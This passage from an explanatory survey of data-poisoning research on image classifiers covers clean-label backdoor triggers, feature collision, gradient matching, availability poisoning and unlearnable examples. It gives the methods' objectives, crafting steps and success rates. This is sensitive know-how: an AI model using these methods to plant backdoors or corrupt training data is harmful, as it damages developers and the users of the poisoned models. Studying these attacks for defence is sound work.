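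Nguyen and colleagues found that putting a patch on 250 hard images of one CIFAR-10 class worked better than putting it on 1,000 random ones. Against a ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 90% with 250 hard images, 78% with 1,000 random images and 31% with 250 random images. Against a VGG19, it was 83% with 250 hard images and 80% with 1,000 random ones. The patches did not reduce clean accuracy.

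This selection relied on an existing network, so the attacker did not have to train one. On CIFAR-10, selecting with a new network trained to tell the target class from unrelated photographs also gave much better results than random selection.

On the traffic signs of GTSRB, selecting images to poison with a network trained on unrelated photographs sometimes worked worse than selecting them at random. With a trigger blended into the image and 5% of the target class poisoned, the success rate against a VGG19 was 25% for random images but 17% when the selection network had learned the unrelated photographs as 200 separate classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network with so many other classes to learn focuses less on the target class, and so measures less accurately which images are hard.

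These attacks used no adversarial perturbations, so they do not show how much selection would add to the label-consistent attack. Perturbing the images may make the choice of images less important, because it can turn an easy image into a hard one.

### How the attack compares with newer ones

The most recent comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who tested their own new trigger alongside nine earlier methods. They used a ResNet-18 as the victim model and averaged the results over five training runs. They also used a ResNet-18 as the crafting model for methods that need one, which gave those methods the advantage of a matching architecture. All the attacks poisoned the same number of images and, where the method allowed it, stayed within the same l_∞ bound.

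The experiments used four datasets. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes with 500 training images each. CelebA-8 sorts photographs of faces into eight classes by three attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. IN-100 contains images from 100 ImageNet classes, each 224 by 224 pixels.

A model with no backdoor also misclassifies some images as the target class. The table gives a rough estimate of this rate, assuming that errors on clean images are spread evenly across all the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, for example, the model poisoned by the label-consistent attack misclassified 5.7% of clean images, or about 0.6% for each of the nine wrong classes.

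| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | l_∞ bound | Label-consistent attack | Estimate from ordinary errors | New trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 0.57% | 0.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 0.15% | 0.2% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 6.11% | 3.0% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 16/255 | 0.13% | 0.3% | 83.8% |

On three datasets, the label-consistent attack did no better than ordinary errors would. The 6.11% on CelebA-8 is about twice the estimate for ordinary errors, but this is weak evidence of a backdoor because some classes there differ by only one attribute, so errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across classes.

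The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with the original study, in which 20 images were already too few. Most of the other older methods also failed in this test. Of the seven that kept to the l_∞ bound, four had success rates below 1%. The best, an attack by Yu and colleagues that combines a perturbation with a shortcut, reached 10%. Such a strict test shows that the new trigger needs very few images, but it says little about how the older attacks rank.

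A shortage of images explains the attack's poor result less well on IN-100, where Yang and colleagues poisoned 40% of the target class. COMBAT, an older method, reached 58% there under the same limits. The perturbation bound was not unusually tight either, since Turner and colleagues had themselves tested bounds of 8/255 and 16/255.

The trigger is a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues also tested the label-consistent attack with its trigger amplified by half, and the results changed slightly. Amplifying a fully black and white square would change nothing, so they had probably limited the trigger to the same small bound. On CIFAR-10, that would make the trigger fainter than any in the original study. If the square also stayed three pixels wide, it would cover almost 1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.02% of an IN-100 image. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a strong correlation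 between patch size and attack success.

Yang and colleagues ran a second comparison on CIFAR-10 that is fairer to the older methods. They poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class, and used each method's published settings.

| Attack | Success rate with 500 poisoned images |
|---|---|
| Label-consistent attack | 23% |
| Narcissus | 50% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61% |
| Invisible Poison | 73% |
| Hybrid | 91% |
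| COMBAT | 92% |
| Sinusoidal trigger (SIG) | 93% |
| Yu and colleagues | 93% |
| Attribute trigger | 95% |
| New trigger | 100% |

The table is not a strict ranking, because the methods do not all change the images by the same amount and the rate for Sleeper Agent covers test images from only one class. Still, the label-consistent attack came last by a wide margin, even though 500 images is well above the number that Turner and colleagues needed.

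Its 23% is also far below the 86% that Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained with the same number of images. Their victim was a narrow ResNet trained without augmentation, whereas Yang and colleagues normally used a ResNet-18 with augmentation. That difference may explain much of the gap, particularly if the trigger was in only one corner. Each figure measures the attack's strength only for a particular combination of victim, trigger and training procedure.

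The sinusoidal trigger, a faint wave pattern across the whole image, shows the same dependence more clearly. It succeeded 93% of the time with 500 images at its published settings and 0.4% of the time with 20 images under the shared limits. It needs no crafting model or adversarial perturbation. The label-consistent attack's extra computation therefore no longer gives the attacker an obvious advantage over simpler methods. On IN-100, preparing the poisoned images for the label-consistent attack took at least 100,000 seconds (more than a day) on one graphics processor, while the new trigger took less than a tenth of a second.

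The new trigger's results also need some caution, since they come from its developers, who chose the number of poisoned images for each dataset. That choice made a large difference on IN-100, where the success rate was 84% with 520 poisoned images but 59% with 460. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was enough for a 74% success rate.

The attack's success also depended on the type of victim model. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the new trigger succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against four convolutional networks, which build up their output from small local patterns. It succeeded 36% and 50% of the time against two transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. These transformers were also less accurate on clean images. Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small for transformers to learn well from scratch, which would also limit how well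 they learn the trigger.

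## How does this differ from untargeted attacks?

Researchers use "untargeted" in two senses. An untargeted perturbation makes a classifier mislabel an input without aiming for a particular wrong class. An untargeted poisoning attack, also called availability poisoning, lowers the victim model's overall accuracy. The label-consistent attack is untargeted only in its perturbation. The attacker raises the loss on "bird" and doesn't care which other class the image moves towards, but wants the victim model to predict "bird" whenever the trigger is present.

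| | To plant a backdoor | To lower accuracy in general |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted perturbation | Label-consistent attack | Basic attack of Fowl and colleagues |
| Class-targeted perturbation | Nearest example: GAN interpolation towards a chosen class | Class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues |

A targeted attack lowers a classifier's loss on a chosen label. GAN interpolation is the nearest example, but it is not an exact one because it changes an image through a generator instead.

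The word "target" can also be confusing, because a class-targeted perturbation moves images towards a class other than the backdoor's target class. If the backdoor's target class is "bird", the perturbation would have to move the poisoned bird images towards another class, such as "truck".

### Any wrong class or a chosen one

With θ as the crafting model's parameters and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε as the bound, the two objectives are:

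- Untargeted: maximise L(x + δ, y, θ)
- Class-targeted: minimise L(x + δ, g(y), θ)

Here y is the true label and g(y) is the wrong label the attacker chose for it. Fowl and colleagues assigned a different wrong label to each class. In one of their ImageNet examples, they perturbed pictures of hens towards "ostrich".

To see the difference, suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture of a dog scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". It converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the loss is for that class. The attacker moves up the slope to raise the loss and down the slope to lower it.

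| Class | Score | Probability | Push when raising the loss on "dog" | Push when lowering the loss on "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.867 | −0.133 | −0.867 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.117 | +0.117 | −0.117 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.016 | +0.016 | +0.984 |

The untargeted objective lowers the dog score, and 88% of its upward push goes to "cat", the nearest wrong class. The class-targeted objective pushes "truck" up strongly and "cat" down, even though "cat" would be the easier mistake. PGD rescales the gradient and uses only its direction, so the smaller numbers in the untargeted column do not make that attack slower.

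An untargeted attack increasingly favours the nearest class as it proceeds. If the scores reach 2.5 for "dog", 3.5 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", the untargeted pushes become −0.737, +0.715 and +0.022, so "cat" now gets 97% of the upward push.

The score for "cat" starts two points below the score for "dog", and the score for "truck" starts four points below it, so a tight norm bound may allow the attacker to change the prediction to "cat" but not to "truck". This is only a rough guide, because the attacker changes pixels and cannot set the scores directly, and a network may be very sensitive to a pattern that raises the "truck" score.

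The untargeted objective suits the backdoor attack well. In the two-feature model, the push on the trigger weight depended only on the probability of the image's own label, so it doesn't matter which wrong class gets the remaining probability.

In availability poisoning, the choice between targeted and untargeted attacks can matter more. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations can make a model assign images to a fairly small number of classes. They suggest this is why class-targeted perturbations lowered accuracy much further on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

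### What each purpose requires

The table compares targeted poisoning with availability poisoning and backdoor attacks. Here, targeted poisoning means an attack that is aimed at one chosen image and uses no trigger, though some papers also count backdoor attacks as targeted. A held-out test measures accuracy on labelled images that the developer kept out of training.

| | Availability poisoning | Backdoor | One chosen image |
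|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs affected | Ordinary inputs in general | Any input with the trigger | The chosen image |
| Training data altered | Nearly all of it, if the victim is a deep network and the changes are small | About 0.6% in the most realistic test on CIFAR-10 | From a single image to about 1% |
| Does a held-out test reveal it? | Yes, if the test images are clean | Usually not | Usually not |
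| Decided before training | Nothing about particular test inputs | The target class and the trigger | The image and its wrong label |

Availability poisoning needs so much poisoned data because deep networks can perform well despite a few bad images. Turner and colleagues note that attacks on accuracy tend to succeed only against simpler models, such as linear classifiers, since a more expressive model can memorise the outliers and still do well on clean data. The results of Fowl and colleagues are consistent with this. When they perturbed 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the victim model was 93.65% accurate on clean images, compared with 93.90% when they left those images out.

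In their earlier manuscript, Turner and colleagues argue that availability poisoning is not very threatening in practice, because a developer can detect it with a held-out test and is unlikely to deploy a poor classifier where security matters. This is reasonable if the attacker wants a bad model in use. The argument is weaker if the attacker only wants to stop anyone from training a good model on the data, as when a company perturbs its users' photographs before publishing them. The developer can then detect the problem with a held-out test, but the test doesn't repair the data.

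They also see attacks on chosen images as limited, because the attacker has to select the images in advance and can affect only those. A backdoor works on images created after the attacker poisoned the data.

A backdoor attack requires someone to put the trigger on the test input, which is not always possible. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a staffed security desk, where a person cannot wear something odd to fool a face recognition system. They also describe a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. An attack on a chosen input would suit both cases.

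### Can poisoning 3% of the data cost more than 3% in accuracy?

Turner and colleagues write in a footnote to the manuscript that if an attacker poisons a fraction ε of the examples (ε here is not a norm bound), accuracy on a held-out set cannot change by more than ε. This claim has two possible meanings, and only one is true in general.

Suppose the developer takes the held-out set from the same poisoned collection as the training data, so that 3% of it is poisoned too. If the model classifies 70% of the clean images and all of the poisoned ones correctly, the measured accuracy will be 0.97 × 70% + 3% = 70.9%. The poisoned images can distort the measurement by at most 3 percentage points, so they cannot hide a large loss of accuracy. But if the attacker has perturbed the whole collection, the distortion can reach 100 percentage points, and the test may not reveal any loss.

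A more literal reading of the footnote is that poisoning 3% of the data cannot lower the model's accuracy on clean images by more than 3 points. There is an argument for this too. If we add r × n poisoned images to n clean training images, a classifier with an error rate of e on the clean images makes at most (e + r) × n mistakes on the whole set, even if it gets every poisoned image wrong. A learner that chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes overall will make no more than that, so its error rate on the clean images is at most e + r.

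The argument needs two assumptions:

- The learner minimises the number of mistakes. Real training minimises a loss, in which some mistakes count for far more than others.
- Its error rate on new clean images is the same as on the clean training images. A deep network can fit its whole training set, poison included, and still do badly on new images.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a counterexample to the argument above. It studied support vector machines (SVMs), which, when linear, add up weighted inputs much like the earlier linear classifier. On IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the developer removed outliers first. Under that argument, the error should have been at most 15%.

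The SVM's loss for an example with margin m is 1 − m, or zero if m is above 1. A poisoned example with a margin of −9 has a loss of 10, as much as ten examples with a margin of 0. Fitting the poisoned example may therefore lower the total loss even if the SVM then misclassifies several clean examples.

The same kind of outlier removal, based on knowledge of the true class averages, worked much better on two image datasets, where the error stayed at or below 4% even when Steinhardt and colleagues added 30% poisoned data. They attribute the IMDB data's vulnerability to its many dimensions and irrelevant features. Shafahi and colleagues cite an 11-percentage-point loss of accuracy from 3% poisoning as evidence that deep networks fail badly, but the figure matches the IMDB experiment, which did not use a deep network.

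*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports larger effects on some data, with 3% poisoned data raising the test error from 3% to at least 21% on Enron emails and from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish. The attack had no appreciable effect on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens. The metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues lowered a deep network's accuracy by 14 points by replacing 2.5% of the training images.

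The literal claim is therefore false in general. But the attackers in these experiments could add or replace whole examples, which gave them much more freedom than making small perturbations to correctly labelled images. For small perturbations, the published figures stay within the claimed limit. When Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire CIFAR-10 class (10% of the data), accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points.

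### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues set out to make a model misclassify one chosen test image t. The attacker starts from a base image b, which belongs to the class he wants the model to predict for t. He then looks for a poisoned image

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β × ‖x − b‖₂²

Here f(x) is the features of image x, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term makes the poisoned image's features match those of the chosen image. The second keeps the poisoned image's pixels close to those of the base image, so that a person will give it the base label. A larger β keeps the image closer to the base but makes the features match less well.

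Suppose the chosen image is a fish and the base is a dog. The poisoned image looks like a dog and has the label "dog", but the features the network extracts from it resemble those of the fish. A network trained on this image is trained to classify those features as "dog", so it may also classify the fish as "dog".

The label-consistent attack and feature collision both make an image look like something else to a network. The label-consistent attack only moves the image away from its own class, whereas feature collision moves it to the position of one chosen image in feature space. Feature collision needs no trigger because the chosen image already has the features that the network learns to misclassify.

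Shafahi and colleagues first tested a victim who takes a network trained on ImageNet and retrains only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image and one poisoned image added to the training set. It succeeded every time, and the victim model's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Average accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The success rate stayed at 100% when they replaced the second term with an l_∞ bound of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

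This experiment favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them, even unusual ones. The researchers say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

A single poisoned image turned the last layer's boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average, measured as the angle between the layer's weights when trained with and without that image. This was enough to put the chosen image on the wrong side of the boundary.

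The attack became much harder when the victim retrained every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested it with one poisoned frog image, aimed at a chosen aeroplane image. Training changed the network's earlier layers until the poisoned frog's features were again among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed among those of other aeroplanes. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Training removed the collision because the two labels conflicted only if the network confused the images, and it could learn to tell them apart.

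They got around this by using about 50 poisoned images made from varied base images and blending a faint copy of the chosen image into each. With the copy at 30% opacity, the attack made a network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 53% on randomly chosen images and 70% on the 50 images that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence.

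The blending weakens the claim that the change is small. If a pixel has the value 100 in the base image and 200 in the chosen one, blending at 30% opacity changes it by 30, far more than the usual l_∞ bound of 8 or 16. The researchers found the copy hard to notice in some images and obvious at 50% opacity. Their victim also started from a trained network and trained it for only ten more passes through the data, so these results do not cover training from scratch.

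Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable when the attacker has that knowledge, but identifies differences between networks' features as an obstacle. Two images with similar features in one network may have very different features in another.

### Gradient matching

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) looked for an attack that would work on networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the chosen image to the training set with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the network to misclassify it. The attacker cannot do this with clean labels, but may be able to perturb other images so that training on them changes the network's parameters in the same way.

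In their illustration, the chosen image shows an otter and the attacker wants the label "labrador retriever". He perturbs some labradors and keeps their labels. Two gradients with respect to the parameters then matter:

- g_t is the gradient of the loss for the otter with the label "labrador".
- g_p is the sum of the gradients for the perturbed labradors with their correct labels.

The attacker minimises

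1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖₂ × ‖g_p‖₂)

within an l_∞ bound. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the gradients, so the objective is zero when they point in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues match directions only, because the sizes of gradients vary too much during training.

For a model with two parameters, suppose g_t = (3, 4) and g_p = (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the victim takes a gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the labradors, the parameters change by (−0.04, −0.03). The loss for calling the otter a labrador then changes by about 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24, so the mistake becomes more likely even though the victim didn't train on the otter.

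Loss maximisation would not achieve this. It can give the perturbed labradors a large gradient, but that gradient may not point in a direction that affects the otter.

Like the label-consistent attack, gradient matching uses a crafting model with fixed parameters, but the gradients have to stay aligned as the victim model's parameters change. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss for the wrong label. If the alignment also stays above some positive minimum, the gradient of that loss eventually approaches zero. The attack can still fail, because the gradient can also be zero where the loss is high. When they measured the alignment in a ResNet-18, it stayed positive on average throughout training on poisoned data but became negative in training on clean data.

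The comparison of objectives used CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and each victim model trained from scratch. Each success rate covers ten chosen images and eight victim models per image.

| Objective | Small six-layer network, l_∞ bound of 32 | ResNet-18, l_∞ bound of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

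MetaPoison, an earlier attack, approximates the bilevel problem by following a few training steps. Feature collision succeeded in one of 80 runs on the ResNet-18, which fits the earlier finding that a network can undo a collision when it learns its own features. The result in the table is for the feature-collision objective without the blended copies that Shafahi and colleagues had needed, so their full attack may succeed more often.

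Here too, when the victim used data augmentation, the success rate fell from 100% to 33% if the attacker had not allowed for it, but only to 91% if the attacker had.

Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images in ImageNet within an l_∞ bound of 8, and the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18. Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas they estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days. They also poisoned ImageNet with a looser bound of 32 and uploaded it to a Google service that trains models for customers without revealing how. The wrong label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five labels in all of them.

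Under the benchmark rules of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the label-consistent attack succeeded in 1% of trials, while gradient matching averaged 30% over three architectures. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials against the architecture of the crafting model but only 8% against a VGG11. Using six crafting models of three types raised the average to 41%. Gradient matching tolerated tight bounds and realistic training much better in this comparison, but its task was easier in one respect, because it had to change the prediction for only one known image, while a backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

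### Later results

Gradient matching is less suited to lowering overall accuracy. In a comparison by Fowl and colleagues, an adapted version reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54%, while plain loss maximisation reduced it to 6%. Each objective did best at the purpose it fits most directly, so a strong result for one purpose is weak evidence that a method will work for another.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how little poisoning is enough to change one prediction when the attacker changes only labels. They define a dataset's robustness for a test input as the smallest number of label changes that allows some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give that input the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method does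 it efficiently in every case. Their tool therefore calculates lower and upper limits on this number.

Changing the labels of two training images out of thousands was enough to let a classifier read one handwritten 0 as a 4. On some datasets, the attacks changed as few as 3% of the labels on average. These attacks make some labels incorrect. The definition also requires only that a suitable classifier exists, but an attacker needs the victim's training to find it.

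## What happens when the whole training set is perturbed?

A backdoor attack leaves most of the training images clean, so the network can still learn what birds and trucks look like. Fowl and colleagues instead perturbed every training image, keeping all the labels and adding no trigger. The networks they trained learned the perturbed images almost perfectly but classified clean photographs less accurately than random guessing would.

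### Accuracy below chance

A ResNet-18 classified 94.56% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on clean data, but 6.25% after training from scratch on images perturbed with 250 steps of PGD under an l_∞ bound of 8/255. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

Random noise within the same bound lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, so training on slightly altered images and testing on unaltered ones can't by itself explain the damage. As in attacks on trained models, the direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size.

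Fowl and colleagues also tried class-targeted perturbations, which move the images in each class towards a fixed wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 victim models on clean test images.

| Dataset | l_∞ bound | No perturbation | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 66.56% | 45.07% | 3.57% |
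| ImageNet | 8/255 | 66.56% | 36.63% | 1.45% |

With the looser bound on CIFAR-10, the two kinds of perturbation were about equally effective. On ImageNet, the class-targeted kind was far more damaging, although even 1.45% accuracy is above the 0.1% expected by chance for 1,000 classes.

Fowl and colleagues suspect that the number of classes explains the gap on ImageNet, because untargeted perturbations can push many classes towards the same few. If images of hens, ducks and geese all acquire ostrich features, those features don't help the victim model tell a hen from a duck, so it has to learn the birds' real features. But if only the hen images acquire ostrich features, those features become a reliable sign of a hen, and the model learns to use them.

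This explanation is a hypothesis, because ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in more than its number of classes, and the experiments did not vary that number separately. The effect of untargeted perturbations also depends on where PGD starts. The untargeted figures in the table come from one of the more effective poisoned datasets, so the usual gap may be wider.

### What the victim models learned

The networks still fit the perturbed training data. The ResNet-18 victim classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals, even though the two versions differed by at most 8 levels per pixel value. Fowl and colleagues describe clean images as adversarial examples for a network trained on perturbed ones.

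Their explanation is that a perturbation adds real features of a wrong class. If the attacker perturbs a picture of a dog towards "cat", the picture gains features that networks use to recognise cats. The victim model trains on this picture with the label "dog" and learns to associate those features with dogs. A clean photograph of a cat also has those features, so the model classifies it as a dog.

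The class-targeted attack makes this explanation easy to check, because the attacker chooses which class each image moves towards. The victim models confused the same pairs of classes as the crafting model, but in the opposite direction. If the attacker had moved dogs towards "cat", the victim models labelled clean cats as "dog". This also explains how accuracy can fall below the one in ten expected from guessing, since a model that has learned to exchange classes systematically is nearly always wrong.

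Fowl and colleagues also replaced the label of each perturbed image with the crafting model's prediction, so a dog moved towards "cat" was labelled "cat". A person would consider nearly all of these labels wrong, but a ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled images reached 75.69% accuracy on clean test images when the labels were the crafting model's full list of probabilities, and 78.98% when they were its most likely class.

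The new labels might also explain this recovery. They come from a trained classifier, so they could pass on information about the classes even if the perturbations contain nothing useful. As a test, the CIFAR-10 crafting model labelled SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and a network trained on the result reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10. That is well above chance, so the labels alone pass on some information, but much less than the perturbed images do. The control is imperfect because house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, and labels on more similar pictures might pass on more.

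A last experiment removed all the cat pictures from the relabelled training set. The remaining images labelled "cat" were pictures of another class with cat features added. The trained network still recognised clean photographs of cats, although it had never trained on one. But it failed on frogs, because the removed cat pictures were the ones that had been perturbed towards "frog".

### Predictive but fragile features

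This explanation builds on the work of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that adversarial examples exist because ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, even one a person couldn't see.

The definition is for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is a function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

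- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the allowed bound, to make y × f(x) as small as possible.
- A useful feature that is not robust is fragile. (They call it "non-robust".)

Two invented features show how this leads to the results of Fowl and colleagues. Suppose shape is robust and fine texture is fragile.

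| Feature | Average of y × f on clean images | Average on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fine texture | 0.8 | −1.2 |

For the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, one gradient step of size 1 from zero gives each feature a weight equal to its average on the training images. Training on the perturbed images with their original labels therefore gives shape a weight of 0.6 and texture a weight of −1.2. The average margin for the correct label is then:

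- on the perturbed images, 0.6 × 0.6 + (−1.2) × (−1.2) = 1.80
- on clean images, 0.6 × 0.7 + (−1.2) × 0.8 = −0.54

The model fits its training images but is wrong about clean ones on average, even though shape indicated the right label throughout. Relabelling the perturbed images reverses the weights on shape and texture, which makes the margin on clean images +0.54. The shape weight now has the wrong sign, but texture outweighs it.

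Ilyas and colleagues had already done a version of the relabelling experiment, but chose the new labels first. They picked a new class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule, then perturbed the image until a standard classifier predicted that class. A network trained on these apparently mislabelled images, with the new classes as labels, did well on the original test set. Fowl and colleagues use much the same images but keep the original labels, so the network learns to associate the features added by the perturbation with the wrong class.

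In the converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained model uses. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy and some resistance to perturbations. This may be why availability poison is weak when it is crafted using an adversarially trained model, since the perturbations would add fewer fragile features to the images.

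*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment of these experiments, accepts that the fragile features are more than quirks of one training set, since they help predict the labels of new, natural images. But these features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without such features, from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. How well a perturbation works as poison may therefore depend on how the attacker computes it.

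### A few clean images undo most of the damage

The attack does not lower accuracy much when some of the data is clean. Fowl and colleagues left part of the training set unperturbed and compared a network trained on all the images with one trained on the clean part alone.

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, all images | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
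| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 45,000 perturbed ones, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than with entirely clean data, at 85.34%, compared with a drop of 88 points when all the images were perturbed. Adding the perturbed images raised accuracy by 3 points over training on the 5,000 clean images alone. In the mixed set, cat features appear both in perturbed dogs labelled "dog" and in clean cats labelled "cat". These features no longer predict a single label, so the network can reduce its training loss by using the rest of the picture.

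Fowl and colleagues use a different standard here, counting the attack as a success if the perturbed images add almost nothing, because the developer has then gained little by collecting them. The attack mostly meets this standard, but it deprives the developer of data and does little to damage the model.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a stronger effect from a newer method. A network trained on a half-clean, half-perturbed dataset reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% for one trained on the clean half alone. With the attack of Fowl and colleagues, the corresponding drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.28 points. If other groups can reproduce the newer result, small perturbations can substantially reduce accuracy even when much of the data is clean.

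### Noise that lowers the loss

An attacker can also ruin training by doing the reverse, which is to make every training image easier to classify. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, called this error-minimising noise. It solves the problem

minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum of L(x + δ, y, θ) over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ]

This objective replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with a minimum, so the parameters and the perturbations both lower the same loss.

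Huang and colleagues train a network on the perturbed images for a few steps, then hold its parameters fixed and use PGD with the sign reversed to change each image in a direction that lowers the loss. They alternate between the two until the network makes almost no mistakes on the perturbed images. The network must train only a little in each round, because most of the reduction in loss has to come from the perturbations.

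Their reasoning resembles the argument about 1 − p in the two-feature model. If every image is easy to classify from early in training, training does not push the network to learn what the images show.

They tested sample-wise noise, which is different for each image, and class-wise noise, which is the same for every image of a class. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on clean test images, with the noise limited to an l_∞ norm of 8/255.

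| Dataset | Sample-wise: clean training images | Sample-wise: perturbed training images | Class-wise: clean training images | Class-wise: perturbed training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% | 14.81% | 70.50% | 3.95% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 60.42% | 12.20% | 76.52% | 2.70% |

The clean figures for ImageNet differ because Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the images in the sample-wise test.

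Class-wise noise is stronger and easier to make, but also easier to expose. Anyone who finds the original of one perturbed picture can subtract it from the published version to recover the noise in every other picture of that class.

Perturbing only the birds in CIFAR-10 made the network fail to recognise most clean birds, but it still recognised the other nine classes. The owner of one class of data can therefore hide it without anyone else's cooperation. Mixing clean and perturbed images within a class removes the effect, as it does for loss maximisation. With sample-wise noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% when the network was trained on only the clean 20%.

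Huang and colleagues also found that noise that raises the loss did not stop a network from learning when they computed it separately for each image. This appears to contradict Fowl and colleagues. The results most likely differ because Huang and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD instead of 250, and the damage grows with the number of steps. Other differences in method may also have contributed. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still cites the 20-step result as evidence that conventional adversarial examples fail as poison, but that result holds only for weakly optimised ones.

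The earlier work on attribute triggers reported that a network performed well after training on a fully perturbed dataset with a bound of 16/255. The strength of the optimisation may also explain this result, since a larger bound does not guarantee more effective poison.

### Perturbations as shortcuts

Raising the loss and lowering it have opposite aims, so it is surprising that both ruin training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for something the two kinds of noise have in common. (This is a different group from the one that combined a perturbation with a shortcut to plant a backdoor.)

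They gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear model on the perturbations alone. It correctly classified all the error-minimising noise, all the class-targeted perturbations and 91.5% of the untargeted ones. A linear model trained on the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly classified only 49.9% of them. The perturbations are therefore much easier to classify than the images, even though each perturbation is different and the attacker did not optimise for this.

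Yu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbations act as shortcuts, features that predict the label during training but are missing or misleading later. In the two-feature model, the perturbation corresponds to the trigger. Unlike in a backdoor attack, nobody adds it to the test images, so the network has to classify them without the pattern it depends on.

To test whether simplicity causes attacks to succeed or is only a property that successful attacks share, Yu, Zhang and colleagues made perturbations designed only to be simple. They gave each class its own random pattern of coarse blocks, varied it from image to image, and added it to the photographs without using a crafting model or considering the photographs' content. The root-mean-square change was at most 6 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, close to the 5.4 levels that Turner and colleagues allowed in their main experiments.

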